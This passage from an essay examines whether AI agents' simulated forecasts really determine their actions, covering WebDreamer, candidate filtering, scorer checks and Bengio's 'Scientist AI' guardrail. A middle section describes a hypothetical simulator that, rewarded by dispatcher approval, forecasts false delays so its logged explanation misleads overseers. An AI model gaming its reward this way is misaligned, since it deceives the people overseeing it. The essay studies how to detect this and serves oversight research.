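where *o* is the current page and sim is the world model. For example, an agent looking for a disk drive simulated clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicked it. With GPT-4o in all the roles, this design raised success on one set of real websites from 26% to 37%. *RLVR-World* (2025) and *R-WoM* (2025) describe agents that choose in the same way.

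Such a design seems to guarantee that forecasts are used. The argument has three premises:

1. The log contains a forecast for every action the agent could have taken.
2. Each action's score depends only on its forecast and the goal.
3. The program always takes the action with the highest score.

If the forecasts had differed enough to change the ranking, the agent would therefore have acted differently. Habit does not influence the choice at this stage, although it does in MuZero's search. If the robot's forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, raising B's to 0.6 would not change its action, because the ranking would stay the same.

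The third premise is easy to satisfy because ordinary software can pick the highest number. Somov and colleagues similarly had a tool do the final calculation, which closed most of the gap between models' steps and their answers. The other two premises are harder to satisfy, and even if they hold, the forecasts may be biased.

### Which actions get a forecast

A rule can only compare the actions it receives. If the robot's language model never proposes route B, the log has no forecast for B, and "B would have made me late" can't be the reason the rule chose A. WebDreamer's filter can cause this problem. Its instructions tell the model to imagine whether each action could be relevant, and allow it to keep just one if that one is clearly best. The rule then has nothing to choose between, because the filter has already made the decision without recording a forecast. In Chen and Chen's full games,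 the agent sampled eight actions and kept the four most frequent, so the scorer received only the actions the model proposed most often.

The overseer can log the discarded proposals too, or have a program add every corridor to the list. But longer lists can make the chosen move's forecast less accurate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested agents that used a language model to compare moves in the board game Diplomacy. The predicted gain from the chosen move grew with the number of candidate moves, but the real gain didn't. The highest of many uncertain forecasts is likely to be too high. Such a forecast drives the choice but misleads anyone who reads it in the explanation.

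A rule of this kind also has to execute an action when the list contains no good one, as *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) points out. That paper's agent sends weak candidates back with the reasons for rejecting them and asks for new ones.

### How the agent asks

The robot could ask "What happens if I take route B?" or "Show me getting stuck behind a cart in route B." Given the second request, a simulator that follows instructions may show a cart because the robot mentioned one. Qian and colleagues found that models answering questions about images mostly used the video generator to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could return a plausible scene that fitted it, and the model kept the wrong guess. The researchers recommend simulating several competing guesses and comparing the results with what the agent observes.

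WebDreamer reduces this risk by sending the same instruction for every action. The risk returns when WebDreamer looks further ahead, because the model then has to simulate its own next steps. Gu and colleagues found that it tended to simulate helpful actions that the predicted page didn't offer. This made every path look promising, so the scores distinguished less well between actions and the benefit shrank at two and three steps.

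### What else the scorer can see

In WebDreamer as published, scores depend on more than the forecasts. The scorer also receives the user's request, the earlier actions and an image of the current page, and has to judge whether the predicted changes are reasonable. A robot built like this could photograph the red marking at the entrance to B, pass the picture to its scorer and get a low score for B whatever the simulator predicted. Like the floor-marking robot, it would then avoid B because of the marking, but its log would show nothing wrong.

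Chen and Chen's results suggest that a scorer can often pick the best action without a forecast. The two larger models did so 85% of the time when they read only neutral text, compared with about 26% for random choice. Their ratings barely changed when they read their own simulations instead, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the two sets of ratings.

These results also complicate the evidence for WebDreamer. Gu and colleagues concluded that simulation was crucial because most of the improvement disappeared without it, but removing the simulation also removes a description of each action. Over whole games, Qwen's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% with its own simulations, and to 87.3% with notes that only recalled what the agent had seen earlier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restating facts that the scorer would otherwise have to find in a long history.

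An overseer can check a scorer by giving both routes the same forecast. If the scorer still rates route A higher, it is using something other than the forecast. A stricter design would give the scorer only the predicted arrival time and battery use, without the route's name or any image. Lin and colleagues' agents similarly computed values from their own predictions alone.

### What the forecaster is rewarded for

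When a fixed rule picks the action from the forecasts, anyone who influences the forecasts also influences the action. Suppose engineers train the robot's simulator on whether dispatchers approve of the route the robot ends up taking, and the dispatchers dislike B. The simulator can then earn reward by forecasting late arrivals on B, whether or not trips there are late. The robot would pass the swap test and its explanation would match the log, even though the preference for A had produced the forecast. To discover this, the overseer would have to send the robot down B and compare its arrival times with the forecasts.

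Gu and colleagues mostly avoided such a reward when they trained their own world model, Dreamer-7B. They trained it to describe how web pages change, using 3.1 million examples of an action and its result. However, they chose among saved versions of the model by how often the right action scored at least as high as the wrong ones. A version with inaccurate forecasts would still have done well if those forecasts gave the right actions high scores. Choosing among versions this way influences the forecasts much less than training on the choice of action would.

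### Separating the forecaster from the chooser

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model learns which theories explain the observed data and how probable each theory is, and an inference machine learns to turn those theories into probable answers to questions. Because the world model learns from the data and the inference machine can in principle learn from examples that the world model generates, neither needs a reward for getting a particular action chosen. The system doesn't act, but *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that it could serve as a guardrail by predicting the effects of actions that another AI recommends.

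A guardrail's forecasts explain less about a robot's choice than forecasts used to rank every option. If the guardrail blocks route B because the predicted collision risk is above a limit, that forecast explains why the robot didn't take B, but if it allows both routes, its forecasts don't explain why the robot preferred A. *AWAM-0* (2026), a robot system, has a guardrail of this kind, a reviewer that applies fixed rules to the predicted result of each manipulation before the robot carries it out. Commands that involve no manipulation bypass the review, so they have no forecast to cite.

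Separation also slows an agent down and can limit its use of its own judgement. WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as an agent that acted without simulating. Zhang and colleagues found that noisy forecasts made an agent's choices worse than no forecasts, and an agent that must follow its forecast can't ignore a bad one. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of such a rule by refusing any action outside the recommended plan. Four of the five agents they tested this way still did better than without a simulator, but GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 50.7 to 40.6 because its own decisions about when to leave were better than those based on the forecast. It scored 59.7 when it could overrule the recommendation. Guaranteeing that a forecast decides the action may therefore make the strongest agents act worse.

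*AI and World Models* points out that Bengio's proposal doesn't define what the world model has to cover. To veto every harmful action, the model would have to forecast how people will think and behave as well as how objects move. For example, a warehouse simulator that predicts only arrival times can't identify and block a route on which the robot would startle someone on a ladder.
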